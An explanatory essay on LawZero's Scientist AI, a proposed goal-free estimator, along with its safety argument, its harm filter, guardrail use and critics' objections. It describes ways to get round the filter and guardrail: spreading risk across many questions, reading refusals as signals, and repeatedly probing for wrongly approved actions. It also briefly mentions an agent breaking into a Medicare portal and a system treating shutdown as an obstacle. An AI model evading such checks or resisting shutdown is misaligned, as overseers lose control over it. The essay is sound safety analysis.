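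Someone can also add a goal later by writing it in a prompt and running the model in a loop. The weights do little to prevent this, but a person has to decide to do it. Barak, who compared a pretrained model to a forklift, argues that developers are still safe as long as they haven't added any scaffolding. For most of training, he says, they need to worry about hackers but not about the model developing goals. He adds that a system can have abilities without intentions. A brilliant hacker needs persuading to help secure computers, whereas a model without goals can break into them or secure them for whoever runs it.

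A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argued that how a system is trained affects whether its builders can choose not to make an agent. A system trained on a company's stock price, taking many actions a second over several years, would almost certainly be a powerful agent if it became competent at all, whatever its builders preferred. A system trained only on the accuracy of its answers might become an agent with a bit of scaffolding, but its builders could choose not to add any. Another commenter doubted that builders could easily stick to that choice. For example, someone who asks the system what code to put in a robot, and installs whatever comes back, may have built an agent without meaning to.

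An agent can appear in a text predictor's output. If the context suggests that a schemer is speaking, an accurate predictor will continue the scheme. The model has no stake in whether this character succeeds, and the character lasts only as long as its text stays in the context. But the character can do damage if a scaffold runs its commands or a reader follows its advice.

### How the Scientist AI works

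LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build a model that neither has goals nor imitates people who have them. LawZero is still testing the components, and much of the design exists only as requirements.

An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever people have written, including lies and threats. LawZero would first turn the training text for its Scientist AI into true statements. Direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems would be recorded as facts, and everything else as something a particular source said. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who make that claim.

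The system has to infer whether each claim is true. When a record shows that an author wrote X, the system has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations for why the author wrote it. Users can then ask about X itself rather than what people would say about X.

The estimator, called the Predictor in LawZero's technical paper, is a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training measures only how well its probabilities fit a fixed collection of data, not what happens after someone uses them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the reason with the example of a football player on the Brazilian team who has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. The player could be right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A forecaster who gets no credit for what happens after the forecast has no incentive to do this.

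Some forecasts change the outcome even if the forecaster is neutral. Suppose everyone in a town reads the estimator's forecast about the local bank. A 2% chance of failure would be about right because people would leave their money there, but a 90% chance would also be about right because they would rush to withdraw it. LawZero would instead train the estimator to predict how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were q. A forecast of q is consistent if that estimate is also q.

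Forecasts of 2% and 90% are both consistent here, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the scaffold, not the estimator, chooses between them. LawZero requires the scaffold to follow explicit criteria that others can audit. Otherwise, an operator who had bet against the bank could ruin it without lying, by publishing the 90% forecast.

The estimator can't come up with hypotheses or write proofs, so a separate generator does. It is acceptable for the generator to be biased or even misleading, because the estimator must approve its outputs. Similarly, lawyers in court can argue as they like, but a neutral judge decides.

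### The case for its safety

Bengio and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous estimator by accident. They define "dangerous" relative to a specified harm, such as a system escaping human oversight. An estimator is dangerous if using it, even with safeguards, would raise the risk of that harm above a set limit. The probability of getting one is at most

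C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of accuracy, measured among all randomly initialised networks with about that accuracy. C is the most that training can multiply this share. Training gives no reward for causing harm, so they expect C to be small.

They expect R to be tiny because a difficult harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares this to winning at Go by playing random moves. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The technical paper gives the example of an estimator that checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each of these 10,000 errors independently had a 1% chance, the chance of them all happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

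Bengio and colleagues present that number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, errors often share a cause. For example, an estimator that had learned to underrate slow psychological harm might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues also concede that they have not shown that R is small for any specific scenario. Experiments could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but could not by themselves prove it correct.

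The argument is still more than anyone has offered for an ordinary base model, but it addresses only goals that arise inside the estimator. LawZero notes that it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

### Limits on what users can ask

To counter misuse, LawZero would limit how people can use the system. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public service may be safe if users can ask only factual questions and cannot ask about the behaviour of agents. The second rule would exclude, for example, asking what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make LSD. Another copy of the Scientist AI would filter out these questions and any others whose answers were likely to cause serious harm. Access to the system itself would need to be restricted and regulated.

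These limits directly address the scaffolding argument. An ordinary agent loop in effect queries the model about what a capable agent would do next, and the rule about agents forbids that query. Under the rule about factual questions, the model has no transcript to continue. Restricted access is meant to keep people from removing the other two limits.

The filter compares how likely serious harm is if the user sees an answer with how likely it is if the user doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks how likely a certain procedure is to produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this answer, the scaffold runs the estimator on both cases. The estimated chance of serious harm if the user sees the answer is 30%, which is far too high, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

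### Asking about many actions and taking the best

A user who can't ask what an agent would do can still ask what would happen after each of many actions. Suppose a bakery owner wants the rival bakery across the street to close within a year. She has an ordinary language model list some things she could do, then asks the estimator how likely the rival is to close if she does each of them. It might give these answers:

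| If I do this | Chance that the rival closes within a year |
|---|---|
| Open on Sundays | 9% |
| Cut prices by 10% | 12% |
| Hire its head baker | 31% |
| Buy its building and raise the rent | 58% |

She tries to buy the building. If the landlord refuses to sell, she adds that fact to her next question and asks about a new list. At each point she picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(goal | history, do(a)),

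where Q is the estimator's probability and do(a) means that she carries out a. The estimator answers every question honestly and has no preference between the bakeries. But together, the owner and the estimator pursue a goal and replan after setbacks. A short program could take her place.

This is search with the estimator as the evaluator. A good estimator would extend this kind of search to projects that no test suite can score and, like a simulator, would let the user evaluate plans without trying each one in the real world.

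LawZero doesn't dispute any of this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that bad actors could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding back what happened after each action. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio presented a similar procedure as a benefit, saying that one can ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and "just produce a policy out of it". He said LawZero's next step after a guardrail is to design an agentic version of the Scientist AI on these principles.

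The rule against questions about agents may not block the bakery owner's question, which is about a shop closing, even though the answer depends on what customers, bakers and a landlord will do. A filter that refused every question whose answer depends on what people do would be nearly useless for public policy. LawZero wants the system to estimate whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions.

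The harm filter has a better chance, since it would block the answer if she asked about poisoning the rival's flour. But it can miss a plan whose steps each add only a little risk. Suppose a harm starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the filter allows any answer that raises the odds by less than 10%. If each answer raises them by 5%, 100 answers multiply them by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, and the chance of harm rises to about 1.3%.

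Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest a risk budget that each answer partly uses up, but leave the details to future work. The filter would also have to recognise that the answers belong together, which is difficult if one person requests them from 100 accounts.

Even refusals can help someone who asks many questions. If the filter releases estimates for toxin recipes that are almost certain to fail and withholds the rest, a refusal is a sign that the recipe might work. The operator could prevent this by refusing all questions about making the toxin, whatever the estimate.

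### Without the limits

None of these limits is part of the weights, so if LawZero released the weights, anyone could run the estimator without the filter and ask it anything. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrails. He said his guarantee covers what the AI does of its own accord and does not stop bad people from misusing it.

The weights might even contain a usable text predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that their design loses no ability, because one could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions from the estimator by asking how likely each possible word is to come next. Someone with the weights could use this method to continue a transcript of a skilled agent at work, which would bring back the imitation that LawZero's data processing is designed to avoid. They could also train the model further by rewarding it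 for results.

Whoever runs the official scaffold also controls the filter and the definition of harm, so a determined operator can misuse the model without a leak. Restricted access therefore protects the public from most users, but not from the organisation that grants it. Bengio now thinks people using AI to seize power may be more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the accident. He wants countries to agree not to use advanced AI to dominate one another.

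Without the limits, the assurance against hidden goals would remain until someone trained the model further. An operator with a harmless goal could build an agent without worrying that the model had a different one. LawZero says the training doesn't produce a sycophant or a schemer, but that it doesn't produce a saint either. The model would also help an operator with a harmful goal, whereas today's assistants sometimes refuse.

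### Answers that call for an agent

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a non-agentic model's answers can lead users to build agents. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best answer might be a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to cure it. This objection applies Armstrong's older argument about tools to Scientist AI.

The estimator has no goal that would bias it towards such a plan. It rates plans that the generator or a user proposes, and the filter can estimate the harm from releasing them. But if building an agent is the surest way to cure cancer, an accurate estimator will give that plan a high probability of success. Safety then depends on whether the filter detects the danger and whether people follow the plan.

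One commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that any system whose advice people act on is an agent. Another replied that a dangerous agent chooses its outputs to bring about certain results, so it would change its advice if it expected people to resist. An honest estimator gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it, so someone worried about a plan can ask it what might go wrong and get an honest answer.

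Other objections concern whether the design can compete. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that an AI that can't explore will fall behind those that can, and that nobody can work out causes from correlations without acting or making assumptions. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that a system relying on these would be indexing human knowledge, not doing science.

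Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search databases and run simulations, then add the results to the information available to the estimator. That answers much of the objection, but the whole system becomes more agentic as the scaffold takes over more of the exploring. LawZero claims that the system's aims would at least be written in code that people can read.

The design may also arrive too late. According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero had raised about $35 million by the spring of 2026, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Wiblin doubted that the approach could be more capable than current methods, because companies would be investing in it if it were. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small improvements to what they already had.

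### Whether a capable model can lack wants

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the more basic objection that a model that is good at long tasks but wants nothing may be impossible to build. In his view, being good at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same property. Any long plan keeps running into obstacles, so a system that succeeds must keep finding its way back to the same target. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

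Soares adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented birth control. A system that has become very good at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Some of the evidence fits his view. Models became much better at long tasks as developers rewarded them for results, and the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal kept trying new routes. The base models in Qin's study, which had not been rewarded for results, recovered from failed tests much less often.

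But Soares's argument applies to whatever completes the task, which may be the whole system rather than the model. The bakery owner and the estimator keep returning to the same target only because the owner keeps asking about it. If she loses interest, the estimator will answer questions about the weather just as readily. Bengio and colleagues reply to a similar objection by separating the part that acts from the part that has to stay neutral.

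Nobody has shown that a system divided in this way can match a model trained for results. A long project involves thousands of decisions about which ideas to pursue, and the generator may need training to make them well. Soares could then argue that the generator itself had come to want things. Under LawZero's rule, any trained component that chooses which tools to use is rewarded only for making the estimator more accurate, not for its effects on the world. That might keep the component from wanting things, but it might also make the system worse at long projects.

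Soares's argument is weakest where the model doesn't have to overcome obstacles, such as when it estimates whether someone else's action will cause harm.

### A guardrail for other people's agents

The model can serve as a guardrail even if people keep building agents. When an agent proposes an action, such as installing a software update, the scaffold uses the model to estimate how likely the action is to cause any harm on a list, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is to build such a tool, which companies could attach to existing models.

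A guardrail needs good predictions but not persistence, so the weaknesses of base models at long tasks matter much less. It also benefits from having no goals. A guardrail with goals might let a dangerous action through because the action served those goals, or cooperate with the agent it was supposed to check.

Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, the estimator would be right whenever it was confident, though its answers might sometimes leave out something it had learned. In a guardrail, such omissions are better than confident errors. If the scaffold blocks every action the estimator is uncertain about, they make the agent less useful but not more dangerous.

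An agent can still look for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail misses a random 1% of harmful actions. An agent that tries 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. If the operator shuts the agent down after three refusals, the chance falls to about 3%. Bengio has said that LawZero will eventually need to design the agents as well, so that they don't exploit such weaknesses. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the estimator with other checks that are partly independent of it.

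Blocking an action is also not always safe. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car driving toward a child has to do something. Bengio and colleagues note that such an agent needs a cautious default action for the scaffold to fall back on.

The guardrail works only where an operator installs it. A company worried about its own agents has good reason to do so, but a criminal doesn't. The table summarises what a non-agentic model assures against each threat and what that assurance depends on.

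| Threat | What a non-agentic model assures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The model acquires goals in training | It has no aims of its own to pursue or hide | The training method works as intended, and nobody later trains the model on results |
| A member of the public adds a goal | The model does nothing until the user acts, and the operator can filter the answers | The filter recognises harm spread over many questions and accounts |
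| The operator adds a goal | The agent has no hidden aims that conflict with the operator's | Laws or outside oversight restrain the operator, because the weights won't |
| Someone with a copy of the weights adds a goal | The same as for the operator, until further training | None of the limits on use apply, so protection depends on keeping the weights secure |
| An imitated agent appears in the output | The model has no stake in the imitated agent's success | Nobody runs or follows the output unchecked; attributing claims to sources may make imitation rarer |
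| Another developer's agent attempts something harmful | A guardrail with no reason to take the agent's side | The operator installs it, defines the harms well and stops agents that keep testing it |
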